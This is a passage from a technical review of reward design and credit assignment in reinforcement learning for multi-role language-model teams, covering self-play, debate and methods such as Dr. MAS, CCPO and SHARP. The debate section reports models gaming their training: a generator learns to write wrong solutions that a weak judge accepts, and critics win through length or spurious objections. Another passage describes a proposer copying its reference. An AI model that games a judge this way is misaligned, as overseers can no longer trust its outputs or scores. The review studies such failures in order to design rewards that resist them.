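$$R=R_{\text{task}}+B_{\text{collaboration}}-C_{\text{latency}}$$

DeepSeek describes the parts of the reward but doesn't give their weights. The collaboration bonus encourages agents to delegate and message one another. The latency penalty depends on the longest chain of steps that had to happen in sequence. If a lead agent plans for 10 seconds, two teammates then work in parallel for 30 and 50 seconds, and the lead reviews their work for 10, the longest chain lasts 70 seconds even though the agents did 100 seconds of work. DeepSeek calculates these times from token counts at fixed speeds, plus the measured running time of tools, so that a busy server doesn't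 distort the reward.

Training on this reward optimizes the sum of its three parts, not the task score alone. A team could earn the bonus by exchanging messages that don't help, and the penalty would discourage this only if the messages lengthened the longest chain. The bonus may still be useful early in training, when a model that rarely delegates has few chances to learn when delegation helps. DeepSeek doesn't say whether the loss includes the teammates' tokens as well as the lead's, and it reports no run without the bonus.

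Other methods weigh the parts of the reward differently. *Parason* (2026) trains one model to reason in parallel branches. It rewards mainly correctness, and adds incentives for the share of tokens in parallel branches and a capped bonus for shortening the longest chain. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains a main agent jointly with its subagents and uses the correctness of the final answer as the only team reward.

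In DeepSeek's tests, teams did better than single agents at every time limit. On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, the share of runs that scored at least 95 percent peaked at 30.04 percent for teams and 20.39 percent for single agents. On FrontierSWE v2, a set of harder software tasks, the average score at 20 hours was 32.90 percent for teams and 28.20 percent for single agents. DeepSeek calls these results preliminary. It compared the best observed team configuration with the best available single-agent baseline. The limits were on elapsed time, so a team could use far more computation than one agent.

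*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) controls for this by comparing teams of ten with equal numbers of independent agents running the same DeepSeek model. Teams led at every budget on three of the eight tasks and tied on three. Independent agents led by about a point on the seventh, and on the eighth they led until both groups reached the maximum score. Much of a team's advantage over one agent may therefore come from having more attempts.

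### Each role receives a score for its own job

With separate rewards, each role has its own expected reward $J_k$. If $\theta_k$ again stands for role $k$'s copy of the shared weights, the expected update is

$$g=\sum_k\frac{\partial J_k}{\partial\theta_k}$$

This is not the gradient of the total $\sum_k J_k$, which would also count how each role affects the other roles' rewards. In some cases it isn't the gradient of any score.

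#### Proposers and solvers

Self-play between a proposer and a solver is the clearest case. The model writes a task in one role and attempts it several times in the other, which gives it an endless supply of practice problems. The solver earns a reward for correct answers. The proposer needs a reward for useful tasks, and a common choice, used in the coding system AZR (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), depends on the solve rate $s$, the share of attempts that succeed:

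$$r_{\text{proposer}}=1-s\quad\text{if } 0<s<1$$

A task that the solver completes in two of eight attempts earns the proposer 0.75, and one it completes in six earns 0.25. The proposer doesn't earn this reward for tasks that the solver always completes, which teach the solver nothing, or for tasks that it never completes, which may be impossible. If tasks that the solver never completes were rewarded, the proposer would do best by writing nonsense.

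Within that range, the two roles' rewards move in opposite directions as the solve rate changes. We can see how this affects the summed update in an example where one adjustment to the shared weights changes the solver's skill $x$, another changes the difficulty $y$ of the proposed tasks, and the solve rate is $s=x(1-y)$. Both $x$ and $y$ start at 0.5, and a sequence of four small changes returns them to that value.

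| Change to the weights | Solve rate | Effect on the reward of the role concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Skill from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.25 to 0.30 | Solver +0.05 |
| Difficulty from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.30 to 0.24 | Proposer +0.06 |
| Skill from 0.6 to 0.5 | 0.24 to 0.20 | Solver −0.04 |
| Difficulty from 0.6 to 0.5 | 0.20 to 0.25 | Proposer −0.05 |

The effects add up to +0.02, although the weights are back at their starting point. If the update were the slope of a single score, the effects around the loop would sum to zero, because the score would return to its old value. They do not sum to zero here because the effect of difficulty on the solve rate depends on skill. So no single number has to rise during training, and the solve rate can stay flat while the solver improves on ever harder tasks. Researchers therefore have to measure progress on problems from outside the game.

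*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai et al., 2025) uses a gentler rule. For arithmetic and algebra, the solver answers each question $N$ times, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise. The proposer earns 1 if the answers partly agree, and 0 if they all agree or all differ. This reward therefore doesn't favor a question with a solve rate of 20 percent over one with 80 percent. For coding, the proposer also writes five tests. The solver earns the fraction of tests it passes, and the proposer earns 1 if that fraction is neither 0 nor 1.

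One 3-billion-parameter model played both roles, starting from a single prompt that named a topic. Its accuracy rose from 79.1 to 94.8 percent on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0 to 60.0 percent on linear equations. A coding version of the model rose from 32.0 to 39.1 percent on programming problems. A control run that rewarded only answer format reached 82.6 percent on multiplication and 55.3 percent on equations, so part of the gain came from learning the format. Majority voting can reward a mistake that most of the attempts share, so the method depends on the model usually being right to begin with.

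The solve rate measures difficulty, but two equally difficult tasks can differ in how much the solver learns from them. *CompassPlay* (2026) replaces $1-s$ with an estimate of that value. For each task that the solver completes sometimes but not always, the method computes the gradient $g_{\text{task}}$ that would train the solver on a verified solution, and compares it with the gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ that would train it on a set of reference problems:

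$$r_{\text{proposer}}=\cos(g_{\text{task}},g_{\text{ref}})$$

The reward is close to 1 when a small training step on the task would move the weights in nearly the same direction as a step on the reference problems. In the coding experiments, the proposer and solver shared a 7-billion-parameter model, and the reference set was 32 mathematics problems. Averaged over three runs, accuracy was 58.4 percent on coding and 50.4 percent on mathematics, compared with 56.9 and 47.7 percent for AZR's difficulty reward. A single run that trained only the solver reached 55.0 and 48.0 percent, so the difficulty reward had not improved accuracy on mathematics. The proposer's tasks still changed in that run because it shared the solver's weights.

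This reward aligns the two roles more closely, since the proposer is now rewarded for tasks that should help the solver on the reference problems. It can still fail, as it did in a theorem-proving version with separate models. The proposer received the theorem whose proof served as its reference, and after 75 rounds, 96 percent of its eligible proposals were near copies of that theorem. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a measure of novelty, which suppressed the copying.

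OPT-Zero, a system from Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, avoids rewarding the proposer directly for the solver's failures. The model writes planning problems, such as how a factory should divide its machine time, together with a mathematical formulation and code. In the other role it sees only the description and has to reconstruct the rest. The rewards are

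$$R^P=R_{\text{valid}}\times R_{\text{correct}}\times R_{\text{struct}},\qquad R^S=w_m r_{\text{model}}+w_c r_{\text{code}}$$

The proposer gets no reward if optimization software cannot solve its problem, and a reduced reward if its own code gives a different answer. The third factor rewards problems whose variables and constraints depend on one another. After each round, the trainer resets the target for this structure using problems that were moderately difficult for the solver, so the solver influences the proposer's reward indirectly. This rule did better than one based on the solve rate.

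Training alternates between the roles, and each phase follows the gradient of one role's reward. Because the roles share weights, each phase also changes the other role. Jiang and colleagues count on this to help, since a model that has learned to write valid formulations should also be better at reconstructing them.

#### An actor, a judge and an editor

Separate rewards can also make sense when all roles are working toward the same result. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, trained a model to translate planning tasks from ordinary language into a formal language that planning software can solve. An actor drafts the specification, a judge estimates the probability $s_J$ that the software will accept it, and an editor repairs rejected drafts using the error messages. The roles share about 95 percent of their parameters. The actor and editor earn

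$$R_A=b_0+\lambda_J s_J,\qquad R_E=b_T-\beta T$$

where $b_0$ and $b_T$ are 1 if the software accepts the first draft and the final version respectively, and $T$ is the number of repairs. The judge trains on a prediction loss, with an extra penalty for confidently approving a specification that fails.

Zhang and colleagues decided against the obvious alternative of rewarding all three roles for the final result, because a good editor would hide the actor's mistakes. Once the editor can fix almost any draft, good and bad drafts lead to the same final score. A shared reward would still favor better teams on average, but it would carry almost no information about the first draft, so it would do little to improve the actor.

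The actor's reward contains $s_J$, a score that the model itself produces, so the same draft can earn a different reward as the judge learns. The training procedure therefore does not optimize a single objective, even though it adds the three losses together. The gradient of a team reward requires a scorer outside the model being trained, and only part of the reward here comes from such a scorer.

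On PlanBench, a set of classical planning tasks, the trained system succeeded on 70.8 percent of tasks, compared with 35.5 percent for a method that prompts GPT-4o to write the specification. The software can accept a specification that doesn't match the original task, and 66.3 percent both worked and matched it. The GPT-4o method involved no training, so the result doesn't show that separate rewards work better than a common one.

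Zhang and colleagues also argue that shared weights limit reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the intended job. If the actor has its own model, training can adjust any of its parameters to exploit the judge. With a shared backbone, most such adjustments would also affect judging and editing, whose own losses would penalize the change. Their proof covers only small changes and assumes that those two losses respond to changes in every direction in the shared weights.

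### One role gains what another loses

In a game between two roles, the rewards may add up to a constant:

$$J_1+J_2=c\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\nabla(J_1+J_2)=0$$

When two roles' rewards always add up to the same total, giving each role that total would make every advantage zero, and the model would learn nothing. Each role has to train on its own return, as though the other were fixed. The update is then $\partial J_1/\partial\theta_1+\partial J_2/\partial\theta_2$, which can be useful even though the total never changes.

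In chess, for example, seeing further ahead helps both White and Black, so each role's term pushes the shared weights toward it, and the two pushes add. After the update, both sides play better, but each wins about as often as before because its opponent has improved equally.

The pushes can also cancel. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from its opponent if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. With probabilities of heads $p_1$ for the matcher and $p_2$ for the opponent, the matcher's expected return is

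$$V=(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)$$

and the opponent's is $-V$. The matcher's slope is $2(2p_2-1)$ and the opponent's is $-2(2p_1-1)$. Now suppose that one model plays both sides and the prompt doesn't say which side it is on, so that it has only one probability of heads, $p$. The sum of the two slopes is

$$2(2p-1)-2(2p-1)=0\quad\text{for every } p$$

At $p=0.7$, the matcher's experience pushes $p$ up and the opponent's pushes it down, each with a slope of 0.8, so on average $p$ stays where it is. This is a poor way to play, because an outside opponent who wants the coins to differ could always show tails and win 70 percent of the time. The safe choice is $p=0.5$, but the update does not tend to move $p$ there.

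Telling the model its role removes the cancellation, because the policy can then have a separate probability for each role. But the game still doesn't settle. If both players start at 0.7, a step of 0.1 times the slopes moves the matcher to 0.78 and its opponent to 0.62, which is slightly further from the balanced point. Repeated steps circle that point and drift outward.

#### Cooperative and competitive games in one training run

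In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied one training method to both competitive and cooperative games. A 4-billion-parameter model played all sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a very small form of poker) and Mini Hanabi, a cooperative card game. In the first two, one player's gain is the other's loss. In Mini Hanabi, both players receive a point for every card that either plays successfully. The researchers also gave each player small rewards or large penalties for the format of its moves, and added a term that discouraged long responses.

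The advantage for player $p$ at turn $k$ is its return from that turn onward minus the average for its role:

$$A^{p}_{k}=R^{p}_{k}-\operatorname{mean}(\mathbf R^{p})$$

Separate averages matter because one role may tend to score higher than another. Suppose the first player averages +0.5 and the second −0.5, and a draw scores 0. If the baseline is the pooled average of 0, a draw gives the second player an advantage of 0, even though that player did better than usual. If the baseline is the second player's own average, the advantage is +0.5.

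A model trained on all three games improved by 28.7 percent on Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game, and by 22.9 percent on a harder version of Hanabi, though it had trained on neither. Yuan and colleagues then placed their trained models in existing agent teams that answer mathematics and science questions. Models trained on competitive games did best in a team whose members debate, and the model trained on Hanabi did best in a cooperative team. In the debating team, the model trained only on tic-tac-toe averaged 75.0 percent, compared with 72.5 for the original model. The largest single gain, 10 points on the AIME mathematics contest, was three problems out of 30. Game training may have improved teamwork, but it also raised the average of the model trained on all three games from 60.7 to 62.8 percent when it answered alone.

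*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes OMAR, which extends self-play to conversation. One 7-billion-parameter model plays every participant in scenes such as a buyer and a seller haggling over a car. At the end, GPT-5 scores each participant on seven criteria, including whether it reached its goal, and OMAR uses each participant's total as that participant's own reward. Training used about 3,200 conversations.

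The participants usually have opposed goals, so the researchers did not expect self-play scores to rise steadily even if training went well. To measure progress, they instead had the trained model talk with the original one in 100 conversations. The trained model did moderately better on the criteria it had trained on and improved more on other measures, especially seeking compromise.

The rewards were only partly opposed, which may explain why competition produced compromise. The criteria also covered the speakers' relationship and believability, and both participants can gain on those at once. GPT-5 was the judge in both training and evaluation, so some of the improvement may reflect what it tends to score highly.

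### Winning a debate and informing the judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a weak judge to supervise stronger models. The two debaters have opposed rewards for convincing the judge. If $r$ is the share of the judge's votes that go to one debater, the rewards are $r$ and $1-r$, and neither includes a term for whether the verdict is right. The designer wants the right verdict, and hopes that a false claim will be harder to defend when an equally capable opponent is looking for the flaw.

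In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) provided early evidence that training debaters only to win can make judges more accurate, as the designer hopes. They trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers, and a debater had to defend the wrong one half the time. The training method raised the probability of preferred arguments relative to rejected ones.

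More recent experiments have used reinforcement learning on open answers instead of assigned sides. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize its own solutions. A frozen, weaker model voted eight times on whether each final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solution, the generator earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Roughly half of each batch trained each role. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

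In the comparison run, the generator trained on the judge's verdict without a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, as it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7 percent. That compares with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when training used the correct answers, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between those two. The debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower, so at any given step the generator had trained less and had less opportunity to exploit the judge.

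The result depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early runs without a word limit, critiques kept getting longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to accept long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also ruled out some useful explanations. Kenton and colleagues think a hacked judge is probably the default outcome of debate training without such restrictions.

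They also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the generator became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The starting model had already nearly mastered the problems, so the researchers limited how long it could reason. Opposed rewards improved solutions in both experiments, but the results differed on whether the judge became easier or harder to fool.

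Making the debaters a team would not solve this. If generator and critic both earned $r$, the update would be fully team-level, and the critic would learn to help persuade the judge to accept the solution. Opposition is useful because it stops the two roles from jointly exploiting the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), however, proves that adversarial debate is sometimes not the best way to learn from a judge, and defines a cooperative version. It treats debate as a learning problem, whereas most earlier theory analysed only the game. It also shows that a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what the model learns.

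The quality of the judge may therefore matter as much as the reward rule. The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference between human and AI judges, and trained debate has so far mostly used AI judges. The paper calls debate training promising but lists the exploitation of judges as an open challenge.

The table below classifies these cases by whether the expected update raises one reward that belongs to the whole team.

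| Case | What each role earns | Team-level optimization? |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel solvers scored separately | The score of its own answer | No, it can lower the success rate of the set |
| SRPO and SPIRAL | The result of the set or team | Yes, approximately |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash team mode | Task score, collaboration bonus and latency penalty | For that combined reward, if all agents' tokens are trained |
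| MARSHAL on Mini Hanabi | Points shared by both players | Yes, apart from the terms for format and length |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | Solver: agreement or tests passed; proposer: moderate difficulty | No |
| CompassPlay | Solver: correctness; proposer: estimated training value | No, though the aims are closer |
| OPT-Zero | Solver: correct model and code; proposer: valid, structured problems | No, each phase follows one role's reward |
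| Actor, judge and editor | A separate signal for each stage | No, though all stages serve one result |
| MARSHAL on tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker | Its own winnings | No, the total is constant |
| OMAR | Its own score for the conversation | No, the goals are partly opposed |
| Trained debate | Its share of the judge's votes | No, and the designer's goal lies outside both rewards |

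## Dividing credit among the roles

When every role receives the team's reward, the average update moves the model toward better team performance, but each update is estimated from only a few episodes. With a *broadcast advantage*, a single number computed from the team's score weights every token of every role, so good and bad work in the same episode are reinforced or discouraged alike. These errors cancel over many episodes. Researchers have tried several ways of dividing the credit so that training needs fewer episodes, and some of these methods also change what the update optimizes.

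### Right on average, wrong in the episode

A team of three roles might have to multiply 17 by 24. A solver proposes an answer, a critic checks it, and an editor writes the final answer. The team receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is 408 and 0 otherwise.

| Episode | Solver | Critic | Editor | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 398 | Finds the error | 408 | 1 | +1 |
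| 2 | 398 | Finds the error | 418 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 408 | Approves | 408 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | 398 | Approves | 398 | 0 | −1 |

In episode 1, the update makes the solver's wrong answer more likely, with the same weight as the critique that caught it. In episode 2, the critic catches the error again, but the editor makes a mistake in the correction, so the update makes the critique less likely. The critic's two rewards cancel out. The solver gets a better signal, since the wrong answer, 398, receives +1, −1 and −1, while the correct answer, 408, receives +1. More episodes would eventually favour the careful critic too, because a team that approves 398 always fails.

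A simpler team shows how the number of roles affects the noise. Let $n$ roles each make one independent choice, which is right half the time, and let the reward $R$ be the number of right choices. The derivative of a role's log-probability is +2 after a right choice and −2 after a wrong one. Multiplying it by $R-n/2$, the reward minus its average, gives an estimate of that role's slope:

$$\hat g_k=1+\varepsilon_k,\qquad \mathbb E[\varepsilon_k]=0,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_k)=n-1$$

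The 1 is the correct slope and comes from the role's own choice, while the rest comes from chance in the other roles' choices. Estimating the slope to within a standard error of 0.1 takes 200 episodes with three roles and 900 with ten. If each role were rewarded only for its own choice, a single episode would give the exact slope. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021) analysed the general case in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* and found that the variance rises rapidly with the number of agents.

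A shared policy avoids part of this problem. If one adjustment to the weights makes every role more accurate, each episode provides $n$ measurements of its effect. In the example with three roles, the noise in the summed slope is 1.15 times the slope, and with ten roles it is 1.34 times. For an adjustment that affects only one role, the ratio rises from 1.41 to 3. A shared policy should therefore learn general skills from a team score more easily than the duties specific to one role.

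Longer outputs also add noise, because each token contributes its own random term and the variance of the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. If 20 tokens out of 2,000 decide the result, the other 1,980 receive the same advantage and add only noise.

### What a baseline may depend on

Subtracting a baseline from the reward is the standard way to reduce this noise. In a team, the condition for doing so safely applies to each role separately. For an action $a_k$ that role $k$ takes in context $c_k$,

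$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid c_k)\big]=0\quad\text{if } b \text{ is independent of } a_k \text{ given } c_k$$

*Fast Sequence Generation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains parameter-sharing agents on a team reward and states that the baseline can be any function that doesn't depend on the agent's own action. The baseline can use the question, the plan that the role read, or work that other roles did independently, but not the role's output or anything that followed from it, such as a later reply.

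In the example above, a fixed $b$ contributes $+2b$ half the time and $-2b$ the other half, which averages to zero. A baseline equal to 1 after a right choice and 0 after a wrong one would contribute 1 on average, and subtracting it would cancel the slope the role was supposed to learn from.

A credit method that passes this test changes only the noise in the gradient estimate. One that fails it adds a separate objective, which may be useful. Rescaling a role's advantage by a positive constant falls between these cases. It preserves the direction of that role's own gradient, but in a shared policy it changes that gradient's weight in the sum over roles, which may change the direction of the sum.

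### A separate average for each role

*Dr. MAS* compares each role's rewards only with the rewards in episodes where that role acted:

$$A_{i,k}=\frac{R_i-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the team reward over all turns that role $k$ took on the same question, so an episode in which the role acted three times counts three times.

All the roles receive the same reward, but their averages can differ because some roles act in fewer episodes than others. In the search team used to test the method, a verifier decides whether to call a search agent before an answer agent replies. Suppose that, in eight episodes on one question, two of the four with a search succeed and all four without one succeed. The overall average is 0.75, so before scaling, the search agent's tokens receive +0.25 in its two successes and −0.75 in its two failures. The update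 therefore makes its outputs less likely overall, whatever the quality of the searches. Subtracting the search agent's own average of 0.5 instead gives its tokens +0.5 in the successes and −0.5 in the failures, which leaves only the difference between good and bad searches.

*Dr. MAS* also derives how much a common average inflates the squared size of a role's gradient. Apart from a correction that is usually small, the factor is

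$$\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ describe all the episodes together. For the search agent above it is $(0.25+0.0625)/0.1875$, or about 1.67. Separate statistics bring it down to 1. The calculation needs no extra episodes, so the method costs almost nothing.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 16 attempts per question, for a solver and verifier on mathematics and for the three-role search team.

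| Task and model size | Shared weights, GRPO | Shared weights, *Dr. MAS* | Separate weights, GRPO | Separate weights, *Dr. MAS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 billion parameters | 56.8 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, 8 billion | 57.8 | 62.3 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, 3 billion | 34.8 | 36.7 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, 7 billion | 41.5 | 42.5 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

The headline improvements of 5.6 percent on mathematics and 15.2 percent on search are relative, and equal 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points. About three quarters of the search gain comes from one configuration, the 7-billion-parameter team with separate weights. Under ordinary GRPO, that team learned to stop calling the search agent. With shared weights, the search gains were between 1 and 2 points.

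Subtracting $\mu_k$ meets the condition for a baseline when the group of episodes is large. With groups of five or eight, as in these experiments, the average includes the episode's own reward and so depends slightly on the action. Dividing by $\sigma_k$ is a rescaling, not a baseline. On the search team that had collapsed, separate standard deviations had a larger effect than separate means. Separate means alone raised accuracy from 28.0 to 39.1 percent, separate standard deviations alone raised it to 42.9, and both together raised it to 43.8.

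For roles with separate weights, rescaling acts much like giving each role its own learning rate. With shared weights, it can also reverse the direction of an update. If the planner's slope along some weight is +1.0 and the worker's is −0.8, the slopes sum to +0.2, so the team gains from raising that weight. Dividing the slopes by standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3 turns them into +2.0 and −2.67, which sum to −0.67, so the update lowers the weight instead.

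Separate averages also don't identify which roles earned the reward. In the multiplication example, each role acts once per episode, so all three roles have the same mean and standard deviation, and every advantage is unchanged. *Dr. MAS* lists credit assignment across agents and turns among the problems it leaves unsolved.

### Running the team with one agent missing

Another approach is to check how the team would have done without a particular agent. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, tried this on a team of two. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. For each question their method, CCPO, also samples answers from the Solver without the Thinker's text. The Thinker's credit is the difference:

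$$\Delta_1=R_{\text{joint}}-R_{\text{solo}}$$

If rewards are 0 or 1, the Thinker gets +1 when the team is right and the Solver working alone is wrong, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong. The trainer then converts these values into bounded rewards and compares the rewards for the same question.

The solo answer doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so $R_{\text{solo}}$ passes the test, as Li and colleagues prove. It may not reduce noise, though. Their theorem compares subtracting it with subtracting nothing, and the variance falls only if the solo reward is closer to the best possible baseline than zero is. But GRPO already subtracts the group average. If the team and the lone Solver each succeed half the time on a question, the team reward has a variance of 0.25 around that average, while $\Delta_1$ has a variance of 0.5 because the solo run adds its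 own randomness. The subtraction can therefore make the Thinker's learning signal noisier than it is under ordinary GRPO.

The Solver can't be removed, since nobody would then give an answer. It receives a mixture instead:

$$r_2=g\,z_{\text{joint}}+(1-g)\,z_{\text{solo}}$$

The two $z$ terms are the standardized team and solo rewards, and $g$ is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the Thinker's past usefulness. It equals 0.5 if the Thinker has made no difference on average. The second term is meant to train the Solver to work without the Thinker as well, a goal separate from the team's result.

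CCPO outscored a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 points on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, with all four models in the main comparison. Other results were mixed. On AMC23, a small set of contest problems, one model gained 15 points and another lost 12.5. With a different optimizer, a third model scored 84.4 percent on MATH500 under CCPO and 87.0 percent under the shared reward. All of these results come from single runs, and CCPO used more computation because of the solo answers. In a separate check, removing the Thinker lowered the trained Solvers' scores by 1.4 to 4.6 points, which shows that they rely on it.

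Li and colleagues also tested SEPO, a method that needs less compute, in which the two roles rate themselves and each other. The ratings adjust a reward of +1 or −1 by at most 0.2, so that correctness still matters most. Because the ratings depend on the text being evaluated, they fail the baseline test. The 0.2 limit is also less effective when every answer in a group is correct, because the ratings are then the only difference between the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that difference to full size.

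### Shapley values and their approximation

Removing one agent can be misleading when agents duplicate each other's work. If a planner needs a report from either of two workers, taking away one worker changes nothing, and each of the two gets zero credit although the team needed one of them. The *Shapley value*, a concept from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by letting the members join one at a time and averaging a member's contribution over every possible order:

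$$\phi_m=\sum_{S\subseteq\mathcal N\setminus\{m\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|\mathcal N|-|S|-1)!}{|\mathcal N|!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{m\})-v(S)\big)$$

$\mathcal N$ is the whole team, $S$ is a group that has already joined, and $v(S)$ is the result that this group achieves. The three members in the example can join in six orders. The planner completes a working team in four of them and each worker does so in one, so their values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which add up to the team's reward of 1. An exact calculation needs the result of every possible group, which means 8 groups for three members and 1,024 for ten.

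SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, takes its name from this formula but computes something much simpler. It masks one worker's contribution, leaves everyone else in place, and scores the result. This is one term of the Shapley average, the one in which the member joins last, so the two duplicate workers would again get nothing. A worker's full reward is

$$0.9\,R+0.9\,(R-R_{\setminus m})+0.1\,T_m$$

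where $R_{\setminus m}$ is the score with worker $m$ masked and $T_m$ measures whether its tool calls were valid. The trainer then normalizes these rewards separately for each agent. All the roles share one set of weights.

Collecting the terms gives $1.8R-0.9R_{\setminus m}+0.1T_m$. If the masked score $R_{\setminus m}$ doesn't depend on what the worker wrote, it is a baseline, and apart from the small tool bonus the worker still learns to raise the team's reward. The masked run can be a much better baseline than CCPO's solo answer because it keeps the plan that the worker received. If some plans succeed with or without the worker and the others fail either way, $R-R_{\setminus m}$ is always zero, and the worker gets no credit or blame for the plan it happened to receive. With several workers, the masked score can depend on what the worker wrote, because masking leaves the other agents'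 interactions in place. A later worker may have acted on the masked report, and some of the report's influence then stays in the baseline.

SHARP gives the planner the team's reward plus a bonus, which is a multiple of the average positive credit among its workers. This bonus depends directly on the planner's choices. The planner gets no bonus for answering an easy question itself, but it does get one if it delegates the same question and would have failed without the worker's report. The bonus therefore encourages dependence on workers as well as useful delegation, and it gives the planner a second goal in addition to the team's reward.

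With an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, rose from 47.00 percent under a broadcast reward to 50.76 percent with divided credit. Credit for the planner alone gave 47.60 percent, and credit for the workers alone gave 48.00. The test set had 200 questions, so the full gain is seven or eight questions. Training time per batch nearly doubled, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question, down from 9,100.

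After training, 12.96 percent of subagents had positive credit and 4.40 percent had negative credit. Masking the remaining subagents, roughly 83 percent, made no difference to the score. Any fault in the scorer also affects the credit. In one of the paper's case studies, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that formal parties did not yet exist, and the team answered accordingly. With the worker masked, the planner guessed "Democratic-Republican". The paper presents this case as an example of a harmful subagent.

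### Token-level credit from later messages

All these methods give each response a single number, although later messages in an episode often show which part of the response was wrong. Wang and colleagues use that information in OPSD4MAS, which they tested on a solver and a verifier with separate weights. An external model reads up to four later responses and extracts short facts, such as corrections and warnings. In one example, a later message corrects a factorization of 2123 from 13 × 163, which is 2119, to 11 × 193.

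The trainer then scores the original response twice, with and without the selected facts $F$ in its context. The credit of token $y_t$ is the difference in log-probability:

$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t,F)-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)$$

If a token in the wrong factorization has a probability of 0.6 without the correction and 0.2 with it, its credit is about −1.1. A neutral word whose probability stays the same gets 0. Training combines this signal with the ordinary GRPO loss, and its weight $w$ decreases as training proceeds:

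$$L=L_{\text{GRPO}}+w\,L_{\text{token}}$$

The credit depends on the token and on replies that came after it, so it is not a baseline. It adds a second objective, which moves the model toward what it would have written if given the later facts. This objective's influence on the update shrinks over time.

The trainer selects facts with two filters. The first favours facts that successful episodes followed and failed episodes violated. The second tests each fact by removing it, and keeps the fact only if its effect on the tokens mostly agrees with the response's own GRPO advantage. Because of the second filter, the method can concentrate credit or blame on particular tokens but seldom changes whether a response as a whole is credited or blamed. In episode 2 of the multiplication example, a fact confirming the critique would make the critique's tokens more likely, but the critique has a negative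 advantage, so the filter would tend to discard the fact.

The method averaged 64.3 percent across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.5 percent for GRPO with *Dr. MAS* normalization. An ablation on three of the benchmarks shows how much the gain depends on filtering.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO with separate averages only | 49.63% |
| Adding the raw later messages | 33.24% |
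| Adding extracted facts, unfiltered | 42.57% |
| Adding facts that passed the first filter | 42.99% |
| Adding facts that passed both filters | 64.91% |

Every version except the last did worse than GRPO alone. Unlike the GRPO runs, the method also needs an external model to extract and label the facts, and extra scoring passes to test each fact.

### Results without individual credit

Older research on multi-agent learning gives some reason to doubt that dividing credit is necessary. A common test was the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of units fights a battle in the game StarCraft II. To work out what each unit contributed, many methods learned a joint value function, an estimate of how well the whole team was doing. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, instead used Proximal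 Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method, and had each unit learn its own value estimate from what it could observe. This did as well as or better than the leading joint methods, with little tuning. Yu and colleagues (2022) reported similarly strong results for PPO on StarCraft and other cooperative games.

These units learned with a value estimate, which is itself a baseline that adapts to each situation, rather than from a raw team score. The results suggest that a good baseline can make it unnecessary to divide credit explicitly, not that noise is harmless. Kuba and colleagues derived the baseline with the least possible variance, and it significantly improved multi-agent PPO on StarCraft. The comparison with language models is also loose, because a StarCraft unit picks from a short list of actions at each step, while a language-model role may write thousands of tokens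 before receiving any reward.

Language-model teams, including WideSeek-R1, have nevertheless improved under broadcast advantages, and Avalon-M1 also uses one. *Who Deserves the Reward?* compares SHARP with several alternatives, including MATPO, which also broadcasts its reward. Averaged over four benchmarks, SHARP scored 32.56 percent, MATPO 30.81, a single agent trained with GRPO 27.89, and an untrained team with a planner and workers 26.34. Broadcast training thus accounts for 4.5 of the 6.2 points between the untrained team and SHARP.

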